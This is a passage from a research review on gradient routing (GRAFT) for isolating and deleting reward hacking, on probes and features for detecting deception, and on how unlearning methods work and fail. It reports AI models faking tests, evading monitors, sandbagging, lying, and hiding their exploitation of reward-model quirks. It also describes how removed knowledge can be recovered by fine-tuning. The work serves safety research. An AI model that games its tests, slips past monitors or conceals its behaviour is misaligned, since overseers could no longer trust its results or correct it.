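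The idealized filter, however, eventually produced the better agent. The routed agent almost never went out of its way to reach a ghost, but it would walk onto one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Deleting the ghost expert had stopped the agent from pursuing ghosts but had not taught it to avoid them. The separation also depended on training the gate. With routing alone, the experts began to specialize early in training, but on average this specialization faded.

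### How GRAFT works

In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method is called gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT). It starts from a finished language model, freezes its weights, and adds two small adapters to the MLP block in every layer:

output = MLP(x) + R(x) + F(x)

The retain adapter, R, should learn the task. The forget adapter, F, should learn the unwanted behavior, and the developer deletes it after training. Both are sets of extra neurons that initially output zero. Together they add about 0.7% more parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model.

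The full record of one attempt at a task is called a trajectory. The monitor's verdict on it determines which adapters it can update:

| Trajectory | Adapters switched on | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Target task, not flagged | Both | Both |
| Target task, flagged as a hack | Both | Forget only, at double strength |
| Anchor task | Retain only | Retain only |

The anchor task resembles the target task but offers no opportunity to hack. It trains the model without its forget adapter, because the developer will deploy the model that way and the target task always trains it with the adapter. Selective Gradient Masking set its reserved parameters to zero on some harmless text for the same purpose.

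The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a penalty. A flagged trajectory updates one adapter instead of two, so without the doubling it would change the model's behavior only about half as much, and the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones. The optimizer also needs an adjustment. It normally rescales each parameter's updates by the typical size of its gradients, which would cancel much of the effect of the masking and doubling.

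GRAFT also changes how the algorithm compares attempts. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each prompt several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has four attempts, where two flagged hacks and an honest solution each earn 1 and a failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so before the division the honest solution gets +0.25 and the failure gets −0.75. Only these two attempts would update the retain adapter, and their sum is negative, so the adapter would mostly learn what not to do. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of the average, which lowers it to 0.5 and changes the two values to +0.5 and −0.5.

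GRAFT does not change the reward, so a flagged hack receives the same reward as an unflagged one. The model therefore has no incentive to evade the monitor, but it also has none to stop hacking while both adapters are on. A developer who used GRAFT on a capable agent would need a training environment that could contain the agent's hacks.

### An arithmetic puzzle with editable tests

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on a puzzle called Countdown. In one example, the model must make 98 from 44, 19 and 35, using each number once. It returns one file with its answer and another with the test that checks it, and receives full reward if the answer passes the test. It can cheat by substituting a test that always passes, removing the rule about using each number once, or switching to an easier problem. The monitor detected every test that always passes and no other hack.

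Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples that included hacks, so that it hacked on 4.7% of attempts when reinforcement learning began. Without intervention, it ended up faking the test on most attempts. A reward penalty eliminated fake tests, but the model then removed the number rule on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as the inequality above predicts for a hack with d = 0. A developer who saw only the monitor's reports and the reward would have judged the penalized model the best of the baseline models.

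With GRAFT, the model faked the test on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to an average of 1.6% over eight runs. On a version of the puzzle that can't be hacked, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points above its starting level, although another table in the paper implies a gain of 19 points.

Routing caused the low hack rate. A control model with the same two adapters but no routing solved as many puzzles after one adapter was removed, but still hacked on about 22% of attempts. Training only on the anchor task, a set of programming problems, taught no hacking but improved the solve rate only slightly.

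Inoculation prompting was a stronger competitor to GRAFT. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable or expected, then drops the instruction after training. Preventative steering uses a steering vector instead of the instruction. Both methods reduced hacking without eliminating it, and both left the model worse at the puzzle than GRAFT did. But when only half of the prompts could be hacked, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and puzzle performance.

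This experiment is weaker evidence about undetected hacks than it seems, because the deletion had few of them to remove. They never became common even with both adapters on, probably because the model had already found an easy hack that earned full reward.

The forget adapter learned something more general than one way of hacking. On programming problems in a similar two-file format, the model with both adapters hacked on 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% before reinforcement learning. It usually did so by writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into the program, a method it could not have practiced on the arithmetic puzzle. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%.

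This generalization was narrow. Ward and colleagues also tried five prompt formats that differed more from the training format. In four of them, the forget adapter hardly affected the hack rate, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter had evidently learned some useful skills as well.

### Six small environments with blind spots

A better test of undetected hacks came from SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six simple environments. In one of them, the model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns 1 point for the right answer. On questions about color, it also earns 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed".

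After ordinary training, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually". With a penalty, it consistently said "indeed". GRAFT did not push the model toward either kind of hack, and deleting the forget adapter greatly reduced both. Results were similar across the six environments. Models trained with penalties or filtering still hacked often, and almost all of that hacking was undetectable. GRAFT had the lowest overall hack rate and still improved on the original model at the intended tasks, though models trained with penalties were often better at them.

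The monitor did affect the reward for some of the training in this experiment. It was hard to design separate anchor tasks for such a small model, so the researchers trained the retain adapter on attempts at the target task, with a penalty for flagged hacks. These attempts made up a fifth of each batch. A follow-up used prompts that couldn't be hacked as the anchor task, with no penalty. Hacking still disappeared, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt. However, training on the anchor prompts may explain the improvement on the intended tasks.

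Ward and colleagues also made the monitor miss more of the hacks it could normally detect. Models trained with GRAFT hacked less than those trained with the penalty method at every detection rate they tried. GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only a random 10% of these hacks.

Changing which hacks the monitor could detect had a larger effect. In an addition task with the same four reward words, the monitor normally catches "indeed" and misses the other three. When the researchers had it miss "indeed" and catch the other three, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time even after the deletion. About four fifths of the original model's hacks in this task contained "indeed", so the reversed monitor probably flagged too few hacks for the forget adapter to learn the behavior first. The same reversal did little harm in two other environments, where, according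 to the researchers, the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks.

### Copying expert trajectories without copying the hacks

The largest experiment used Qwen3-32B and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a fixed set of trajectories. More capable models had produced these trajectories while solving multi-step programming tasks, and half of the trajectories contained reward hacks. The researchers labeled a random 20% of the hacks and left the rest mixed in with the honest work, so about 44% of the unlabeled data were hacks. They trained the retain adapter alone on a random 1% of the unlabeled data because there was no hack-free anchor task.

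Each model attempted 99 new tasks with exploitable grading, once with an instruction to cheat and once without. When told to cheat, the GRAFT model never hacked. The original model hacked on roughly 30% of tasks, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while a model with two adapters and no routing hacked on about 80%. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. Each method had only one training run, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

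Without the instruction to cheat, models trained with most methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks. These included the version without routing, which solved more tasks than GRAFT. GRAFT's advantage therefore appeared only when the model was told to cheat. A model that refuses that instruction also disobeys its user, which Ward and colleagues say may not be desirable.

Isolation alone can't explain the result. The original model already hacked on about 30% of tasks when told to, and its weights were frozen, so deleting the forget adapter could only have restored that rate. The retain adapter must have suppressed the model's existing tendency to hack. It may have learned to offset the forget adapter during training, which would push hacking below the original rate once the forget adapter was deleted.

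### Why undetected hacks might disappear too

An undetected hack updates both adapters, so the retain adapter could be expected to learn it. Ward and colleagues propose three explanations for why it often doesn't:

- Preempted exploration: the model already earns a high reward from detected hacks, so it has little to gain from discovering others.
- Inoculation: the forget adapter already makes undetected hacks likely, so each one produces only a small update.
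- Absorption: as with unlabeled text in pretraining, more of the learning goes to the part that already has the relevant features, here the forget adapter.

Preempted exploration fits the results from the arithmetic puzzle, but it can't explain the 32-billion-parameter result, where the data were fixed, or the small environments in which undetected hacks continued throughout training. Inoculation probably contributes but may not be enough. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a method that first trains an adapter on the unwanted behavior, then freezes it and trains a second adapter alongside it. GRAFT outperformed this method in the 32-billion-parameter experiment, which suggests that training both adapters together helps further.

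The evidence for absorption is also weak. Exploratory tests of GRAFT in small environments did not show the strong separation in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues reported.

The design of the adapters seems to matter. GRAFT isolated behavior less well when the researchers replaced the extra neurons with LoRA adapters. They suggest that this is because LoRA adapters change the same weights. In the extreme case, each adapter adds a freely trainable matrix to a weight matrix W, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. The loss then depends only on the sum, so

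∂L/∂Δ₁ = ∂L/∂Δ₂,

and every unflagged attempt changes both adapters identically. Separate neurons don't have this symmetry. Roland and colleagues, by contrast, had found little difference between small MLP blocks and LoRA adapters when isolating subjects during pretraining.

### Can steering vectors replace the labels?

In July 2026, an independent researcher tested an approach without a monitor on programming problems from *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark in which the model can overwrite the function that checks its code. Qwen3-4B almost never does so at first, but after ordinary reinforcement learning it does so on about 79% of problems.

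The researcher computed a steering vector from about 20 pairs of hacked and honest solutions and used it to classify attempts for routing. At first, the deployed model's hacking rate was zero, compared with 32% without routing.

A control using a vector for vampires versus werewolves then produced the same result. Even a random direction reduced hacking to 9%. To speed up training, the researcher had inserted four hacks from another source into each early batch, but no honest solutions from that source. The vectors only had to distinguish inserted text from the model's own, which almost any meaningful direction could do.

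Once the model generated all of its own attempts, the vectors were poor classifiers. The researcher scored them with a measure that gives more weight to precision, the share of flagged attempts that are hacks, than to recall, the share of hacks that get flagged. A classifier with 45% precision and 45% recall would score 0.45. No vector made without labels scored above 0.5. A vector fitted to the true labels reached 0.69 at best, so a single direction was a limited classifier even when the true labels were known.

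The last attempt used initialization instead of routing. Two LoRA adapters started with opposite signs of the hacking direction, in the hope that hacks would be easier to learn in one of them. The trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529, and removing the hack-oriented adapter cut this by about 63%, to 0.195. But a control with the signs reversed ended at 0.22, a small difference for an evaluation on 32 problems. Much of the drop may therefore have come from removing half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half.

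Better detectors could still supply the labels. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) describes a monitor built from the internal states of an early version of a coding model, without any hacks generated by the model itself. The unchanged monitor still detected hacking after reinforcement learning had made it more common. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to label each attempt by restricting all updates to a set of directions taken from clean training. This delayed hacking in the paper's mathematics experiments.

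### What routing a behavior depends on

GRAFT can tolerate many missed hacks, but false alarms could be more damaging. When the monitor flags an honest solution, only the forget adapter learns from it, and the developer later deletes what that adapter learned. The GRAFT experiments varied how many hacks the monitor missed, but not how many honest attempts it flagged. They also used simple rules as monitors, whereas a developer would probably use a language model. The language-model judge in *Steering RL Training* caught about 85 to 95% of hacks but judged only half of all attempts correctly, so most of its errors were false alarms. A judge that flagged fewer honest attempts might suit GRAFT better, even if it missed more hacks.

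The part that remains after deletion also has to work on its own. Cloud and colleagues distinguish capabilities, such as finding the shortest path to a ghost, from dispositions, which determine whether the agent uses those capabilities. Security research and criminal hacking require many of the same capabilities, so the disposition to cause harm may be easier to isolate than the capabilities. But a developer who deletes a disposition can't freely retrain the model to repair the damage, because retraining could bring the disposition back, so the remaining part must immediately cope with situations that the deleted part used to handle.

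Anchor training is meant to prepare it for this. GRAFT did about as well without anchor training on the arithmetic puzzle, but in the small environments, leaving it out reduced performance on the intended task to almost zero in two cases and below the original model's level in a third. An anchor also can't make up for a target task on which the model only hacks. In one version of a sorting task, the model hacked on every kind of prompt, so it never produced correct answers for GRAFT to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest attempts more worthwhile.

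Undetected hacks must also resemble detected ones closely enough for the forget adapter to cover both. "Indeed" and "actually" are near-synonyms that earn the same reward, but faking a test and looking up a leaked answer may have much less in common inside the model. A real monitor is also most likely to miss the hacks that least resemble the ones its designers anticipated.

Even where these conditions hold, a penalty may be good enough. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties failed and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. In *Steering RL Training*, penalties usually prevented hacking even with inaccurate monitors, but reduced coding performance. Some of those monitors made random errors, so no kind of hack consistently escaped detection. A developer with several monitors could also use some for penalties and others only for routing.

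## Can deception be isolated?

The monitors in the GRAFT experiments detected hacks with simple rules, such as checking whether a test always passes. No such rule exists for deception, because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest in this sense. Anchoring a concept or routing its gradients requires such examples before training can begin.

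### Four behaviors under one name

A model may state a falsehood because the user asked for one, play a character who lies, leave out something relevant, or mislead someone to achieve a goal. The labels for these behaviors come from different sources.

| Behavior | Usual source of labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood on request | The instruction to lie or be truthful | The user asked for the lie, so it misleads nobody |
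| Role-play as a liar | Comparison with what the model says in a neutral setting | The model may be writing fiction |
| Concealment | A judge, often another language model, that knows the facts | An incomplete answer may be innocent |
| Strategic deception | The model's written reasoning, or a scenario that rewards lying | Unwritten plans go unnoticed, and a reflex can look like a plan |

Role-play is common in deception research because it makes models lie readily. In one example from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and adrenaline, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

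Comparing answers across settings can also fail because a prompt can change what the model believes. Gemini models that were told they were Qwen, another company's model, kept saying so when questioned. Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, its answer was honest, and labeling it deceptive would be wrong.

Identifying concealment requires a judgment about what the model should have mentioned. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared a language-model judge with a human on 120 responses. They agreed on 82% of the ratings for omission and 85% for fabrication. The judge sometimes reported an omission because the answer did not repeat every known fact. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) adds a third mechanism, true statements with misleading framing. Luikham had planned to study this too but had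 trouble getting a model to do it without instructions.

Strategic deception is the hardest to label. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarized loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behavior changes with what the model thinks the monitor believes, which takes far more work than running a classifier over text.

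*The Point of No Return* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using five environments where incentives rather than instructions lead to deception, and where the setup determines the labels. But a model can also respond to an incentive by reflex.

### How much do the kinds share?

If deception were a single feature, one good probe should detect most of it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B by pairing simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest. They wrote separate instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

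A probe with generic instructions averaged 0.689, the best single probe averaged 0.721, and the best specialized probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. The last figure is too high because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they chose it using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The outputs of the 16 probes fell into four clusters, so deception in this model may involve a handful of directions.

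On one part of MASK, the generic probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. In one failure of this kind, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie. A developer who used the probe's outputs as labels would route some honest answers to the part of the network reserved for deception.

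Luikham compared instructed deception with spontaneous deception, which a model chose because the scenario gave it an incentive. In Llama-3.1-70B, the directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The directions clearly overlap, but ablating the instructed one would leave about 73% of the squared length of the spontaneous one for fabrication and 81% for omission (1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity).

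Those directions came from the model's responses. When taken from the last token of the prompt instead, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular, yet subtracting either one reduced spontaneous deception. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average omission score fell from 49.7 to 17.4 with the instructed direction and to 14.0 with the spontaneous one. The model may therefore have more than one direction that can increase or decrease deception, and deleting one could leave another. However, random directions also turned 35% of fabricated answers into honest ones, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the model in general.

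Instructed deception is the easiest kind to label, but probes trained on it generalized less well than probes trained on spontaneous deception. The spontaneous-deception probes were 98% accurate on instructed deception, while the instructed-deception probes were at most 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. When the instructed-deception probes also had to name the type of deception, they recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

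### Choosing a subspace for a deception probe

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines whether a probe fails on new kinds of deception because it uses the wrong directions. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other datasets. Two involve a simulated trader that may lie about using inside information, and the third involves sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

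They first found the 100 principal components of the role-playing data, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. A greedy search then started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the result on the new dataset. The probe's weights came only from the role-playing data, but the search used labels from the new dataset to choose the components, so its results are an upper bound.

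Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without those labels. A language model read the role-playing examples that activated each component most and least, described the contrast between them, and rated how well it would carry over to other situations. They built the subspace from the 19 components that got the highest rating twice. The table gives AUC for the two datasets on which the ordinary probe did badly.

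| Directions available to the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The greedy probes needed only 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset. The components with the most weight in the ordinary probe transferred no better than the full set of directions, so that probe had relied largely on details of the role-playing scenarios. On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, leaving little room for improvement.

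A greedy search on each of the three full datasets chose 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five components appeared in more than one of these sets. Three random sets of those sizes, drawn from 100 components, would have about 3.5 such components on average. These results do not show that deception occupies one subspace of about a dozen dimensions. The sets may overlap so little partly because different components can substitute for one another in a probe. The study covers one model and one training set, and Yoo and Skapars did not ablate any components to see whether the model would still deceive.

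### Features with deception labels

Sparse autoencoders provide causal evidence, though much of it is anecdotal. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, treacherous turns and biding one's time. Setting the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value made the model plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

In another test, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word. It can't do this, but it said it had. Raising the activation of a feature for openness and honesty made it answer accurately, as did raising one for internal conflict. So at least two features could correct the same lie, and neither represented deception itself. The researchers warned that they had not shown any of these features to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

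*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B in a game where it could gain by lying about its faction. The model kept lying even after researchers turned down features with deception-related labels as far as the software allowed. Either the features did not capture the mechanism or their automatically generated labels were wrong. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that probes using autoencoder features had no clear advantage over probes using raw activations in detecting lies by Gemma 2 27B. The main exception was a dataset in which the model was under pressure to avoid harm.

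### Ablating deception and retraining

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tested whether deception comes back after repeated removal. The model was DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, and "deception" meant giving a false answer to a prompt that asks for one. Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders on two of its layers, using 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, and scored each feature by

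(highest activation on false statements) / (average activation on true statements).

Each cycle ablated up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, then fine-tuned the model on only the false statements for five epochs. The deception score dropped after every ablation but recovered during fine-tuning, often to above its earlier level, and showed no lasting decline over ten cycles. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the network and entangled with its other abilities.

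The experiment is too weak to support this. The score that came back is based on feature activations and does not directly measure how often the model states falsehoods. Because the score divides a maximum by an average, even a feature that behaved identically on true and false statements would normally score above 1. Fine-tuning on false statements also teaches a model to produce them, regardless of what it had lost. Kapelko did not run a control that ablated random features. Most of the rise in perplexity happened during the fine-tuning, so repeated training on a narrow set of sentences may have caused it.

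A model this small probably has little ability to represent what its reader believes, so the experiment can't show much about strategic deception. The experiment also started from an already trained model, whose training had done nothing to concentrate deception in one part of the network.

### Warnings activate the same features as the act

Much of the text about deception in a language model's training data is meant to prevent it, such as guides to spotting fraud. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) studied a similar problem with insecure code. Llama-3.2-3B wrote insecure code in 16.7% of tests before fine-tuning, 83.3% after fine-tuning on insecure code presented as correct, and 76.7% after fine-tuning on the same kind of code with warnings not to use it. Every output of the model trained with warnings also included the warning. Fine-tuning on descriptions of the vulnerabilities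 without any code raised the rate only to 33.3%.

Enkhbayar then examined a different model, Gemma 2 2B, with a sparse autoencoder. A feature related to running code activated at 150 to 180 on insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 on safe code. A probe trained on the code without warnings also recognized the code with warnings.

This evidence that models confuse describing an act with performing it is weaker than it sounds. Both kinds of text contained the insecure code, so a feature that responds to the code should be active on both. The reported rates are also all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. That is too few to show that warnings make no difference. None of the tests involved deception.

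Still, the result is a reason to expect problems with labeling the training data. If a developer routed a fraud guide to the module reserved for deception, the module could learn both how to commit fraud and how to recognize it, and deleting the module would remove both abilities. If the guide went to the rest of the network, its examples of lies could teach deception there.

Enkhbayar found that the timing of an intervention mattered. Setting four related features to zero while the fine-tuned model ran left the rate of insecure code at 88%, but fine-tuning with the identified features held at zero reduced it to 0%.

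### Isolating what deception depends on

In 2025, researchers working on gradient routing set out an agenda for what they call selective modularity, in which training separates only the abilities that matter for safety and leaves the rest of the network unstructured. One proposal is to isolate abilities that deception relies on, rather than deception itself. For example, a model can't deliberately behave well only during training unless it can tell when it is being trained.

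The proposal is also meant to limit what a model learns from bad rewards. Suppose a model happens to manipulate its environment during training and earns a high reward. If it understands its situation, it could learn a general tendency to seek control, but without the necessary concepts it might learn only a narrow habit or nothing useful. The researchers hope absorption would make this practical by letting them label only a few central concepts rather than every passage that bears on them. Their most ambitious example is a physics assistant with no knowledge of human society, cybersecurity or its own implementation.

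Awareness of being in a test may be easier to label than deception. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) labels each instance of this awareness with a marker in the model's output. The paper also describes an earlier model that researchers trained to write Python type hints during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering that model toward "deployment" made it write fewer type hints. But the paper reviews mixed evidence on how awareness affects behavior. Adding or removing reasoning about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly in one study, but had at most small effects on open models' answers in another.

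The main objection to isolating deception is that ordinary work needs the same abilities. A coding agent has to know whether it is in a test environment or on a live server before it deletes a database. An assistant has to represent a user's false belief to correct it, just as a deceiver does to exploit it. A general assistant could not manage without much knowledge of people, though a physics assistant might.

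Such knowledge is also hard to confine. GRAM learned much about cybersecurity from general text, and deleting a module could not remove that knowledge. Knowledge of people and their motives is even more widespread. The agenda acknowledges that useful separation may be prohibitively expensive.

### The nearest attempts

As of early December 2026, no paper on arXiv appears to train deception, or a deceptive persona, into a separate module and then remove it. GRAFT did this with reward hacking, but Smith and colleagues think tampering with tests is more likely to be a reflex than a strategy. The selective modularity agenda suggests localizing dishonesty but says it is unclear how to route such an abstract concept, since a passage that involves dishonesty also contains much that the model should learn.

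*Inoculation Adapters* comes closest to a removable bad persona. It covers nine setups, with unwanted traits including sycophancy, hate speech and emergent misalignment (a broad tendency toward harmful behavior that a model can pick up from narrow training data). In one setup, the first adapter learned from harmful answers and the second from reckless sports advice in French. After the researchers discarded the first adapter, the model answered in French and was less misaligned than a model trained with inoculation prompting. The average result over the nine setups was too uncertain to show how much better the method is. Discarding the adapter also can't remove a trait that the original model already had.

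In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) did the reverse by putting an honest persona in a removable adapter. They used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks of a reward model, such as a preference for irrelevant population figures, and to deny doing so. The adapter is off while the model answers and is then turned on to review the answer, so training the reviewer can't change the model's ordinary behavior.

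The best version flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. Without the adapter, the model flagged none of the bad answers. An ordinary Llama model caught only 46.1% of them from the text alone, so the honest persona apparently used information inside the model that had produced them. Each version was trained only once, and the figures come from the best of two to four review prompts. The adapter isolates only the reviewer, and whatever produces the concealment remains in the main model's weights.

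## Does isolation make removal cleaner?

Isolation might make knowledge easier to remove because researchers know where in the network the knowledge is, and because the knowledge shares little with everything else the model has learned. Deleting a reserved module relies on both properties, so the results for Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM can't show which one matters. Post-hoc unlearning allows a more direct test, because researchers can give an unlearning method the right location in a model where no knowledge is separated, or withhold the location in a model where much of it is separated.

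### How RMU works, and why it is easy to undo

The usual baseline, RMU, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It picks one layer and a random direction u of length 1, then fine-tunes the model to minimize

α_f · ‖z_f − c·u‖² + α_r · ‖z_r − z_r⁰‖².

In this loss, z_f is the activation vector at that layer for a token of forget text, z_r is the activation vector for a token of harmless text, and z_r⁰ is the value of z_r in the original model. The constant c sets the length of the target vector, and the two α's set the balance between the terms. The first term pushes the activations for every token of forget text toward the same meaningless vector, and the second keeps the activations for harmless text near their original values.

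RMU changes few weights. In one typical setup for a 16-layer model, the loss applies at layer 7 and training adjusts only the MLP weights of layers 5 to 7. The later layers keep whatever they had learned about the subject targeted for removal, but they now receive activations they can't use.

Those activations may also still contain much of their old content. If z_f has become c·u plus a remnant of the original vector, ablating u removes c·u and leaves most of the remnant. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that an intervention of this kind mostly restored the model's coherence on hazardous topics and recovered a significant part, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

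An attacker doesn't even need to know about u. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), fine-tuning on general web text restored biology performance to about its original level, usually within 100 steps. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model. That is a fair criticism of fine-tuning on the forget set, but general web text teaches little hazardous biology. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* addresses the objection by training the model on four fifths of the removed facts and testing it on the remaining fifth, which can't be inferred from the others.

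*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Unlearning teaches the model to associate words from the forget set with a disrupted internal state, so a single such word in a harmless question can make the model malfunction. RMU can therefore fail both by leaving dangerous knowledge in the weights and by damaging answers to harmless questions that share vocabulary with it.

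### Does it help to know the location?

Many unlearning methods first estimate which weights hold the target knowledge and then change only those. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of making that estimate on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The facts to remove were about invented authors. Each MLP neuron has a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream when it is active. Each method picked the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant, and unlearning could change only those.

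To compare methods fairly, Lee and colleagues blended each unlearned model with the original in 20 steps and plotted how much each blend forgot against how much it retained. The area under this curve is larger when forgetting causes less loss of the knowledge meant to be retained. A random 10% of value vectors scored 0.529 on one model and 0.582 on the other, while the best of the three methods scored 0.525 and 0.542.

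This could be because the methods were modifying the wrong parameters, so the second experiment fixed in advance where the facts to be forgotten would be learned. Lee and colleagues trained each model on the facts to be kept, then trained only a randomly chosen 10% of value vectors on the facts to be forgotten. They then ran four unlearning methods, including RMU, either on those vectors or on a different random 10%. Targeting the correct vectors gave no detectable advantage. The p-value was above 0.3 in all 16 comparisons, and one method scored slightly higher on the Llama model when applied to the wrong vectors (0.625 against 0.619).

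Unlearning in the wrong location can work by cancellation. Suppose a neuron adds a vector w to the residual stream when someone asks about an invented author. Another neuron that is active on the same question can learn to add −w. The answer disappears just as it would if the first neuron had been deleted, but w is still in the weights. This must have happened in some form in the wrong-location runs, because the vectors that had learned the facts never changed. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of parameters. That holds for the model's outputs, which are what they measured. They didn't test relearning, where a canceled fact and an erased one should differ.

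Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that it mattered where in a model they made their edits. They edited facts such as which sport an athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Earlier interpretability work had divided this kind of recall into two stages. First, some MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the activations at the athlete's name. Later components then extract it and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training probes on every layer and noting where the correct sport suddenly became readable.

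The researchers compared editing the lookup layers with editing the components that causal tracing selects. Causal tracing corrupts the input, restores one component at a time and measures the effect on the final answer, so it tends to favor the extraction stage. After the edit, the researchers retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the causally traced components recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Edits to the lookup layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. After edits to the causally traced components, a probe on the early layers could still decode the original sport almost perfectly.

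The evidence for the relearning advantage comes from a single task. Relearning was too easy to be informative when the researchers edited every athlete in a sport, and too hard on a second set of facts, whichever components they edited. The edits also replaced true answers with false ones, so part of the resistance to relearning may come from a strongly learned false answer. Still, Guo and colleagues also edited the same number of parameters in randomly chosen MLP layers as a control, and editing the lookup layers worked better.

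*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports a similar result for activations. Ablating one French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French but not from understanding it. A developer who looks for the part of a model that controls an output may find only the last step in producing it.

### A model with the answer key built in

To check whether an unlearning method targets the right weights, researchers need to know which weights store the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) borrowed gradient masking to create models where this is known. They continued pretraining 1- and 7-billion-parameter models on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let text about each group update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text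 could update all the weights. When each group's share was only 1% or 2%, the models did not reliably memorize the details.

The model then had to forget three groups and retain three. The location score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups' masks shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 means the changes were targeted no better than chance. The table shows the results for email addresses in the larger model. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and OracleGrad is a simple method that is given the true masks and changes only the weights in them.

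| Method | Forget answers still reproduced | Retain answers reproduced | Change in MMLU, points | Location score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
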